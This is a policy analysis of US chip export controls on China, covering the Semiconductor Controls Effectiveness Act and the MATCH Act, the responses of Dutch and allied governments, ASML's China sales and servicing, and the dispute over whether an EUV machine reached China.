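Those who think the controls work point out that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that Chinese labs say they are short of chips. CFR argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, under which a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. But Huawei plans nothing close to thirteenfold growth in a year.

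The opposing view is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened, and that developers began adapting their models to those chips. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, and the research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end market. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

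The controls can hold China back now and still weaken the US position later. So far the extra domestic output has not come close to replacing what China lost. Even if the controls caused all of Huawei's 2026 Ascend production, those 880,000 H100e would about equal the chips that Washington approved for sale in half a year. Whether the United States will lose its advantage in the 2030s because of the controls depends on how much they speed up improvement at Chinese factories, and the evidence on that is thin. The acceleration that Hugging Face describes coincided with tighter controls, but also with an AI boom that raised demand for chips everywhere, and foreign memory made much of the acceleration possible.

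Beijing's treatment of the H200 also weakens the case for easing. If controls were the main reason China supports its own chipmakers, permission to buy Nvidia chips should have reduced that support. Instead, Beijing kept most of the chips out and, according to The Information, wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors. Perhaps years of controls had already convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, in which case easing came too late to test the argument fairly.

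### The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act

Congress could require the government to work through these questions. In April 2026, Representatives Stanton and Issa introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, which would order a report on every American control on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The State Department's intelligence bureau would write it with BIS and the Director of National Intelligence within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

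For each control, the report would have to state the original purpose and then assess, with numbers as far as possible, the effect on:

- China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities;
- its ability to develop, make and buy advanced chips;
- the revenue and world market share of its chip industry;
- its AI capabilities, including computing capacity and how much people use its models;
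- the revenue of American companies, and whether any lost sales went to allied or Chinese competitors;
- America's long-term technological lead.

It would also have to say whether each control still achieves its purpose, whether foreign suppliers undermine it, and which controls have failed while harming American industry. The main text would be unclassified and online, with a classified annex if necessary.

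BIS's annual report to Congress devotes one paragraph to the effects of its controls. The rest mostly records activity, such as licences, checks, penalties and convictions, which cannot show how much computing power the controls deny anyone. The bill would fill much of that gap and give the main job to an agency that does not run the controls and has less reason to defend them.

The bill has two weaknesses as a way to detect erosion. It would require the government to report the "impact" of each control but not to state what it assumes would have happened without that control, so two agencies could report very different impacts from the same data. It would also require only one report. To show a trend, the government would have to repeat the report with the same methods, or at least publish its estimates of licensed, smuggled, domestic and rented capacity in a form that a later report could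 update.

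## Tracking the support of partner governments

China's ability to make its own chips depends heavily on immersion DUV lithography machines, which no American company sells. ASML makes most of them in the Netherlands, and Nikon makes a smaller number in Japan. The United States therefore needs other governments to keep these machines from Chinese factories, much as it needs Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan to stop finished chips from passing through to China.

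The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that "there remains a lack of alignment" between American controls and those of its partners, especially on chipmaking equipment and components. The report named no countries or machines. The statement suits the administration, which wants allies to do more, but it confirms that a gap exists. An analyst judging erosion has to find out whether that gap is growing.

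### Judging governments by what they do

Government statements are weak evidence of support. A minister may promise cooperation to avoid a tariff, or denounce an American bill that his country will end up obeying. Allies bargained over export controls in this way throughout the Cold War. In its annual report, BIS counts as progress that several countries agreed to align with American controls as part of trade agreements. Those governments made their promises during tariff negotiations, and their customs officers may or may not stop any shipments as a result.

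Conduct is harder to fake. The table lists six kinds, roughly in the order in which weakening support would show up.

| Conduct | What to record | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing decisions | Applications granted, refused or left to lapse | Early, often with no announcement |
| Access for inspectors | Days between a request and a visit, and visits refused | Early |
| Data sharing | Whether customs and company records reach foreign investigators | Early, but outsiders rarely see it |
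| Servicing | Which installed machines engineers may still maintain | Early, though factories feel it months later |
| Control lists | Each item, its technical threshold and its destinations | Late |
| Prosecutions | The charges, the law behind them and the outcome | Last, often years after the shipment |

A partner government that is losing interest in export controls will probably leave its control list unchanged and enforce it less. Repealing a control is public, and Washington would notice at once, but officials can approve a doubtful licence or delay an inspection without asking parliament.

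A partner government's support can also grow without any change to the control list. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, describes an example from the first Trump administration. An ASML EUV machine was due to go to a Chinese customer, and it contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped. This was the most important Dutch decision of the whole period.

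An analyst comparing lists item by item should therefore also record how each government decides licence applications. Two countries can list the same machine while one refuses every application and the other grants most of them. US licensing decisions need the same scrutiny. According to BIS, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones. It also ended an arrangement that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China receive chipmaking equipment without licences. If a partner changed nothing in 2025, the gap between its controls and those of the United States therefore widened, even though its own support had not weakened.

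### The Netherlands and Japan since 2023

In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment. They did not publish it, so outsiders have to judge compliance by the rules that followed. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's most advanced DUV machines on 1 September.

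Servicing remained in dispute. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance by the manufacturer's engineers and soon become unusable without it. Washington pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing machines in China, and in June 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, went to The Hague to discuss tighter controls. ASML's Chinese service contracts were still in force at that point, according to Nieuws.nl's *Reuters* (2024).

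In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for two of ASML's older DUV lithography machines, the 1970i and the 1980i. Techzine's *Nederland "harmoniseert" ASML-restricties met VS* points out that the US already restricted both through its authority over ASML's American components, and that ASML expected little to change. A tally of new Dutch controls would count this as a tightening, although it barely changed what China could buy.

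Decisions on sales to Chinese customers moved from Washington to The Hague. The Dutch government accepted responsibility for refusing those customers and for the political consequences, which is a sign of support. It also gained the power to approve sales that Washington would have refused. Only the Dutch licensing decisions, by machine and customer, could show which of these mattered more.

Servicing is still the clearest difference between US and partner controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies maintain equipment in Chinese factories even if they could no longer sell it there. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may therefore do servicing work that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not.

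The other difference concerns sales of less advanced DUV machines. By one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340, so more than 170 arrived after the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. Many of them were probably below the understanding's thresholds, so the increase doesn't mean that either government broke it. But some of China's DUV machines make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders reckon that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%.

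### What ASML earns in China

ASML's revenue from China is the best public substitute for the missing licensing data, but published figures for it differ. For 2025, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts China's share of revenue at 27%, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts it at 33%. ASML's annual report, as quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives 29.1% of total net sales, or about €9.52 billion.

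The 33% is probably China's share of machine sales, which is the figure ASML breaks down each quarter. Total sales also include servicing and upgrades. Mixing the two produces false trends, so each figure needs its base:

| Period | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Machine sales |
| 2024 | About 40% | Machine sales |
| 2025 | 29.1% | Total sales |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | Machine sales |
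| First nine months of 2026 | 19% | Total sales |
| 2026, forecast | About 20% | Total sales |

The 40% and the 19% are calculated on different bases, so comparing them overstates the fall in China's share.

China's share of ASML's sales can mislead even when it is measured consistently. The forecast fall from 29.1% to 20% in a single year is mainly due to the AI boom increasing other customers' spending, rather than to tighter Dutch licensing. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. A fifth of that is about €8.9 billion, only about 7% below ASML's sales to China in 2025.

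Estimates of what a servicing ban would cost need a similar check. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%. Servicing and upgrades worldwide brought in €8.19 billion in 2025, or 25.1% of ASML's sales, so lost servicing alone would explain his figure only if China accounted for more than half of that income. If China's share of servicing matched its share of total sales, losing all the Chinese servicing income would cut revenue by about 7%, so Dassen's figure probably includes lost machine sales too.

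### How the MATCH Act would work

In early April 2026, lawmakers from both parties proposed the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). The bill would give allies a deadline to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and would impose those restrictions on their companies if they did not. It would also name five Chinese companies in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) lists them as Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, leads the Senate bill, and its sponsors include the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

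The original House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that matter.
2. Meanwhile, American diplomats ask each supplier country to block those machines from all of China, and to refuse licences for selling or servicing anything at the listed factories.
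3. By day 90, officials tell Congress which countries have not agreed.
4. By day 150, they either certify that every supplier country has acted or send Congress a list of those that have not.
5. For countries on that list, the United States imposes the controls itself.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. They would choose what goes on the list, but it must include every immersion DUV machine, regardless of performance. "Servicing" covers repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. Foreign-owned factories already operating in China would be exempt.

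The last step is an extraterritorial control, meaning an American rule that applies to goods that foreign companies make and sell. American jurisdiction over a foreign machine normally depends on how much American content or technology it has. The House text would cover a foreign machine with any controlled American content, or with chips presumed to be made with American technology, software or equipment. Since nearly all modern machinery contains such chips, few machines would be exempt. Officials could get the same result by restricting how ASML uses the American parts it buys.

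Commerce could lift these controls for a country that adopted its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its controls. The law would expire after five years. It would also require a yearly report on the scope of American and allied controls on each listed machine, an official version of the item-by-item comparison. The report would show changes to lists and licensing policies, but it wouldn't have to include the number of licences each ally grants.

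Press accounts give the deadline as either 150 days or eight months because the House and Senate versions differ. According to Amuse on X, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its text 36 to 8 in April with a 240-day limit, while the Senate version kept 150 days with a possible 90 more. The Senate version also requires officials to certify that diplomatic options are exhausted and that more delay would cause material harm. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with allies might be slow to make that certification.

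The 150-day deadline looks short even for a willing ally. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in principle in January 2023, but Japan took about 177 days to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands took about 217. CSIS argues that neither country could simply join a small group controlling DUV machines, because both would need demanding legislative work at home. Missing a 150-day deadline would not by itself show that an ally had refused.

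### Opposition and the defence bill

The Dutch government told its parliament in May 2026 that it had raised objections to the bill with members of Congress and the administration, mainly about its extraterritorial reach. For months the objections seemed to be enough, because bills to curb sales of chip technology to China kept stalling. The scandal over Jensen Huang then changed the mood in Washington. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees called for Congress to put the bill into the must-pass annual defence act (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*), which made the bill much harder to stop.

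The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing. The next day the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws, and that if the bill passed he would ask the administration not to enforce it.

Other European governments backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden. Germany has its own commercial stake, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage from Europe. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in disagreement among Western countries, but Dutch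 news outlets report the same opposition.

On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" at a joint appearance in Paris with President Macron, who said Europe must show solidarity when a member comes under economic pressure. The Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress, warning that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, as quoted in Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*.

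The bill still went into the defence package. Tim Scott's approval on 3 December also covered the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that the negotiators had made one concession to toolmakers by letting ASML and others apply for American permission to service restricted machines in China. The earlier text would have led to refusals.

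The Dutch rejected the compromise on 4 December. Sjoerdsma said their position had not changed and that the Netherlands would have to find a way to stop the bill from taking effect if it became law, according to 观察者网's *荷兰罕见硬气* (2026). The article also cites a JPMorgan estimate that the restrictions would lower ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10% from earlier forecasts. Jetten announced a letter to Congress on 4 December and plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sjoerdsma expects the vote in mid-December.

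The concession's value depends on how BIS decides the applications. If it refuses most of them, the ban will remain in practice, but if it grants most, ASML's engineers will keep working much as they do now, with permission from Washington as well as The Hague. The number of service licences granted in 2027 would therefore be a better guide to the law's effect than its wording.

The bill could also push two measures of erosion in opposite directions, by reducing the number of machines China gets while weakening Dutch cooperation. Washington can impose its controls without Dutch agreement, but it still needs The Hague's help in areas such as customs data and visits to companies, where the loss could show up later. One public sign of weaker cooperation would be an EU move to use its blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign rules. Sjoerdsma has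 said that the EU should quickly examine how to protect itself, but did not commit to a method. Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML's importance to American chipmakers as leverage.

Amuse on X argues that the bill is unnecessary because a president can already get what he wants by bargaining, as Pompeo did over the EUV machine. The Dutch decision to license the 1970i and 1980i also supports this argument. But American officials under two presidents have asked the Dutch to end servicing since at least 2024, and ASML still provides it.

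### Whose rules are unequal?

Supporters of a US bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment say that differences between allies' rules let China buy from one ally what another refuses to sell. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Goodlander's office, quotes a supporter who says that China has used these differences to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools. He adds that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese one and the third largest American one.

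Those rankings show that all three countries sell China a great deal of equipment, but not that buyers switched from American to allied suppliers. ASML's sales are a poor test. China bought more of its lithography machines because Dutch rules allowed it, and ASML has no American rival that could have lost those orders. Tokyo Electron is a better test, since it competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials in machines that deposit and etch material. If its sales to China rose in the banned product lines after an American ban, while American sales fell by a similar amount, the supporters would have strong evidence of switching. They would also have to allow for Chinese toolmakers, whose share of the Chinese market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, by the broker Bernstein's estimate.

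The Dutch have their own complaint about unequal treatment. Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament it was inconsistent for Washington to demand new restrictions from its allies while letting "very high-quality AI chips" go to China. The complaint has considerable merit, given how many chips the administration has approved for Chinese companies. Huang argues that banning chip sales speeds up Chinese rivals, and Dassen makes the same argument about DUV machines.

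The best American reply is that a chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can print chips for many years, so selling chips while blocking sales of the machines can be consistent. The charge of inconsistency also applies more to the administration than to Congress, since some of the MATCH Act's backers, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, want to stop the chip sales too. But the AI Overwatch Act targets Blackwell-class chips, so licensed sales of the weaker H200 could continue, and the Dutch would still have grounds to complain.

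Grievances like these are worth tracking because support costs partners money. CSIS gives the example of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. Partly because of American pressure over that rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. Trump then agreed to suspend the rule for a year, so Dutch officials might reasonably hesitate to take another risk for Washington.

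### Membership of Pax Silica

Membership lists are the easiest measure of support to compile, but they can overstate it, as the Dutch case shows. In June 2026 Sjoerdsma went to Washington to sign the declaration that made the Netherlands a member of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries, including Japan and South Korea, that coordinate their AI supply chains. On the same trip he told Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and members of Congress that he objected to the MATCH Act, Reuters reported.

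His position was consistent, because the group's members cooperate to prevent supply disruptions, which the Netherlands also wants to prevent, but membership does not commit a government to refuse a DUV licence or call ASML's engineers home. An analyst who scored partners by membership would have recorded a gain in Dutch support that June. In the same month, American officials were worried that an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denies. Taiwan would score lower than the Netherlands because it has endorsed the group without signing, although it makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips and its cooperation matters at least as much.

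The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with military uses, decides by consensus. Russia is a member and can therefore block additions to the common list, which is one reason the United States turned to smaller understandings such as the one in 2023.

### Transit countries

For Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, support mainly means stopping chips and servers from moving on to China, so permits, prosecutions and shared records matter more than thresholds for chipmaking machines.

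In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. This gave customs officers a Malaysian law to enforce. The law's effect depends on how many people apply, how many applications the government refuses, and whether it punishes anyone who does not apply.

The Blackwell rack found in Shanghai is a test of Malaysia's support, because Gigabyte says it went to a Malaysian customer months after the country's permit rule took effect. If the rack passed through Malaysia, someone either obtained a permit to send it on or broke the law. Malaysian officials can check their own files to find out which, and a prosecution would be much better evidence of support than the rule itself.

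Singapore went further in February 2025, when it charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about where the machines would end up. It has since charged companies in the Aperia group. Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors charge people with lying to suppliers. A buyer who told the truth, or whose supplier never asked, might have committed no offence there. The number of Singaporean cases therefore depends partly on how carefully companies such as Dell and Super Micro question their customers.

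Singapore's investigators also need help from abroad. In November they complained that Super Micro had given them only limited cooperation. An analyst should record data sharing in both directions, because a partner that asks for records and does not get them may stop asking.

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply them. It brought its own charges in August 2026. Gigabyte reported that Taiwanese investigators had not contacted it, but this means little so far because the report came only three days after the story of the Shanghai rack broke. It would be more significant if they had still not contacted Gigabyte by the spring, because the records of most server shipments begin in Taiwan.

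The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want large numbers of American chips for their own data centres, and BIS says that in return they have committed to keeping those exports consistent with American national security. The annual report calls the security conditions strong but does not give the number or results of inspections in either country.

Both governments also have a strong incentive to cooperate while they wait for deliveries. If the Emirates lets an inspector into a half-built data centre in Abu Dhabi within a week, that is some evidence of its support. Equally quick access two years later would be stronger evidence, because the chips would be installed and the Emirates would have less to gain from Washington.

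## When allies disagree about the evidence

In June 2026 the United States and the Netherlands disagreed over whether China had obtained an EUV machine. American pressure has kept ASML from exporting these machines to China since 2019. On 19 June Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned* reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders that one of its EUV machines might be in China. The claim is still unresolved. The two governments were arguing about several things at once, and better evidence would have settled only some of them.

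### What each side said

After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML wrote a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and circulated it in Washington. It lists 314 machines in operation around the world and 26 decommissioned ones, with none in China. ASML says it can detect when a machine loses its connection, and that customers cannot move one without its help. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so ASML argues that moving one unnoticed would be nearly impossible (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

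Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components that would work in EUV systems. They would not show the evidence, citing the sensitivity of the information and its sources, and would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine. ASML denied the shipments.

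In July, The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reported that ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. Some people briefed on Lutnick's claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". (They meant "unverified" in its everyday sense, not as the BIS rating.)

The Dutch government did not open an investigation, but the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that it would if there were something to investigate. In written answers to parliament on 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), he said that nothing currently called for enforcement and declined to say whether Washington had shared any evidence. An internal note prepared a week earlier, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), described the press reports as "rumours".

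Outsiders cannot tell whether Dutch officials examined American evidence and found it weak or never saw any. This matters for judging Dutch support, because they would have tested the claim only in the first case.

By early December, neither government had published evidence, and there were still no reports of an investigation or a penalty. In late November, Bakolia could still describe only the June concern and ASML's denial. Meanwhile, Congress moved towards passing the MATCH Act, which would restrict Dutch machines whether or not the allegation is true.

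Bloomberg asked the American officials why the government had not punished anyone if they had evidence. They declined to comment. The lack of punishment is a weak reason to doubt the evidence, because the administration has also held back where the facts are clearer. For example, the same officials complained that ASML supports SwaySure, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Washington could force ASML to stop but has not.

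### Counting 340 machines

By ASML's count, 314 of the 340 EUV machines it has produced are in operation and the other 26 are decommissioned, so the inventory gap is zero. An inventory of EUV machines should be much easier to check than one of AI chips, because one company made them all and there are only a few hundred, each the size of a school bus. But no government has said that it checked ASML's figures.

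The 26 decommissioned machines are the obvious place to start, because ASML's online monitoring is reassuring only about machines that are running. ASML says it also knows where the decommissioned machines are, but it has not said publicly where, or whether they are still in one piece.

ASML's point about servicing is a good reason to think that a Chinese factory could not run a stolen machine for long, but a laboratory that wanted to take the machine apart and copy it would not need ASML's engineers to keep it running.

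Random sampling is little use here, though it would work well for a large registry of chips. If one machine out of 340 were missing, inspectors who visited 34 at random would have a 10% chance of discovering it. For a 95% chance, they would have to visit 323. They might as well count all of them, which is feasible because only a few chipmakers, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, own the machines.

### Four claims in one dispute

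Lutnick raised the possibility that a complete machine had reached China, while his colleagues talked to Bloomberg about components and complained about ASML's legal sales of DUV machines. Many industry experts told The Economist that a whole machine was highly unlikely, but some thought parts could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other companies. Six months earlier, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) had described the knowledge that former ASML employees took with them.

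| Claim | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete ASML EUV machine is in China | None | A full count by inspectors, or a serial number or photograph from China |
| EUV parts reached China | Anonymous officials' claims, which ASML denies, and Reuters' sources on second-hand parts | Shipping records with part numbers, and a record of what happened to each decommissioned machine |
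| Former ASML employees took EUV knowledge to China | Reuters' sources and Chinese patent filings | Employment records, and a court's comparison of the Chinese designs with ASML's |
| ASML sold China DUV machines that can make advanced chips | Nobody disputes the sales | Nothing, because the disagreement is about policy |

The two sides may not contradict each other on parts. ASML says it has never shipped China anything "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". The officials alleged shipments of components that could be used in one, which is a wider category. For example, a general-purpose pump might fit their description without making ASML's statement false. Transport equipment might also fall outside ASML's statement, because it is used on a machine rather than in it. The statement covers only ASML's own shipments, not those of its suppliers or second-hand dealers.

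Under Dutch law, too, a part can be useful for EUV and still be legal to export without a licence. The foreign ministry says that items which "explicitly fall under these rules" need one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report of*). A list of the part numbers in question would show whether the two governments disagree about what ASML shipped or about what it should have been allowed to ship.

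### The Shenzhen prototype

According to Reuters, scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said that a team of former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip as of August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Most of the experts The Economist consulted think a fully functional machine could take a decade.

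The project relied heavily on overseas chip specialists. Recruiters offered them signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some who joined worked under false names. ASML binds its staff to confidentiality, but European privacy law limits how far it can track them after they leave. Court rulings are also hard to enforce in China. ASML won an $845 million judgment against one former engineer in 2019, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

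The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. Two sources said it used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment.

Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher who called the prototype a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. That criticism is fair about the engineers, since the Dutch government was still developing staff-screening rules for research institutions when the story appeared. It is less clearly fair about the parts, because the "older ASML machines" may have been DUV models that ASML sold to China legally, and the only components that Reuters' sources described as restricted were Japanese.

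The prototype might also explain Lutnick's claim. An informant who reported a working EUV machine in China, with ASML parts and run by ASML veterans, would be describing the Shenzhen laboratory accurately. Someone further up the chain could easily think ASML had built the machine. No public evidence shows that this happened, but it would fit the description "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

The prototype is a warning that the controls could erode in the future. A substitute weakens them only when it makes chips in useful numbers. The main obstacle is the optics. The researchers have struggled to get anything like the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, so the controls on the most difficult parts seem to be holding. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, would look for a powerful, reliable light source that does not cause too much contamination.

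Announcements are a poor substitute for those measurements. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled its own EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Its reported performance was far below what chipmakers need (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thought China might be publicising such prototypes to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless.

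Beijing, American officials who want tighter controls, and ASML can all gain when Chinese progress looks fast. The officials can cite it as proof of leaks, and ASML can cite it as proof that controls create competitors. Analysts should be suspicious of claims of fast progress because they suit all three.

### Advanced chips from older machines

By exposing each layer several times with DUV machines, SMIC and Huawei already make chips of less than 7 nanometres, a generation that previously needed EUV. (Chipmakers label generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer.) SMIC's Kirin 9030 Pro was the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in a Huawei phone in late 2025. SemiAnalysis judged its performance similar to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

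According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литograф* (2026), Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment and that its chip industry still used DUV. This is slight evidence against the idea that an ASML EUV machine is making Chinese chips, but Yu would be unlikely to reveal it if one were.

A phone chip is unusually good evidence of what a factory can do, because anyone can buy the phone and take the chip apart. It is much weaker evidence of how many chips the factory makes or what they cost to make, and it is not evidence that anyone broke a rule, because ASML could legally sell most of its DUV machines to China.

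Washington and The Hague can reach opposite conclusions from the same Kirin chip. American officials see erosion because they wanted to stop China from making chips like this, while Dutch officials check whether each machine had the licence it needed and find that their rules worked. ASML sped up shipments of some DUV machines before the Dutch controls on them took effect, which was legal but frustrated the Biden administration.

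ASML (2025) told the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur that the machines it supplies to Chinese chipmakers are old technology that cannot make the most advanced chips. This is right if "most advanced" means TSMC's newest products, but it does little to reassure an American official worried about Huawei's AI chips.

Nieuwsuur had found an even clearer example of technology reaching China legally, in a sale that a tally of Dutch violations would not include. In 2024 ASML sold a component to a research institute in Chongqing. The institute belongs to a Chinese military-industrial group and says it houses the country's only national laboratory for military chips. ASML said that the items on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic parts that needed no licence, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*. The foreign ministry called exports to China's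 defence industry "undesirable" but said that not every component plays a strategic role.

Chinese chips made with DUV machines will soon be harder to interpret as evidence. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that China plans to build five of its own immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. Once the Chinese machines work reliably, a new Chinese chip will no longer imply that a Dutch or Japanese machine printed it.

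### "There is no leakage"

Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, argued against the MATCH Act on 30 November 2026, saying that the EU and its members had effective export controls and that "there is no leakage". Whether he was right depends on what counts as leakage.

The statement is most plausible if it means that no company has sent controlled chipmaking equipment from the EU to China without a licence. ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) supports this reading, because it also quotes him as saying that the EU had managed exports of "these sensitive technologies" quite well. No public evidence contradicts him, though the American officials' secret evidence might. But he can only know that the authorities have found no such case, and that depends on how hard they looked.

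The statement is doubtful if leakage includes controlled European goods that reach China through other countries. Reuters' sources described a second-hand trade in parts from ASML's suppliers, with intermediaries hiding the buyer's identity, but they did not say that those parts were subject to export controls.

AWP's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmassnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* reports him as saying that there are no loopholes ("Schlupflöcher"), a different claim that is much harder to defend. A loophole is a legal way around the purpose of a rule. The component that went to Chongqing without a licence looks like one, and, from Washington's point of view, so does ASML's servicing of machines it could no longer sell.

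The statement is worth recording only as a claim that the EU knows of no unlicensed exports of controlled chipmaking equipment to China. Figures for inspections, seizures and refused licences would show how much weight that claim deserves. The statement is false if it means that China gets nothing from Europe that helps it make advanced chips. It would also be false as a description of EU export controls in general, given the "ghost trade" in controlled goods recorded as exports to Central Asia and Armenia.

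### Secret evidence and different starting points

Two honest governments can disagree about the same tip if they start with different beliefs. Suppose an informant's report is ten times more likely if an EUV machine is in China than if it isn't. Dutch officials, who trust ASML's records, initially put the chance that a machine is there at 1 in 1,000. The report raises their estimate to about 1%, which hardly justifies an investigation. American officials, who know that China has a secret EUV project, start at 1 in 20. The same report raises their estimate to about 34%, so they would be negligent to ignore it.

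A full count of the machines would bring the American and Dutch estimates closer together, while arguing about the informant won't help much, especially if the Dutch cannot see the report. Suppose the count finds all 340, and there is only a 1% chance of that result if a machine is gone. The American estimate then falls from 34% to about 0.5%, and the Dutch one from 1% to about 0.01%. The remaining disagreement is too small to affect policy.

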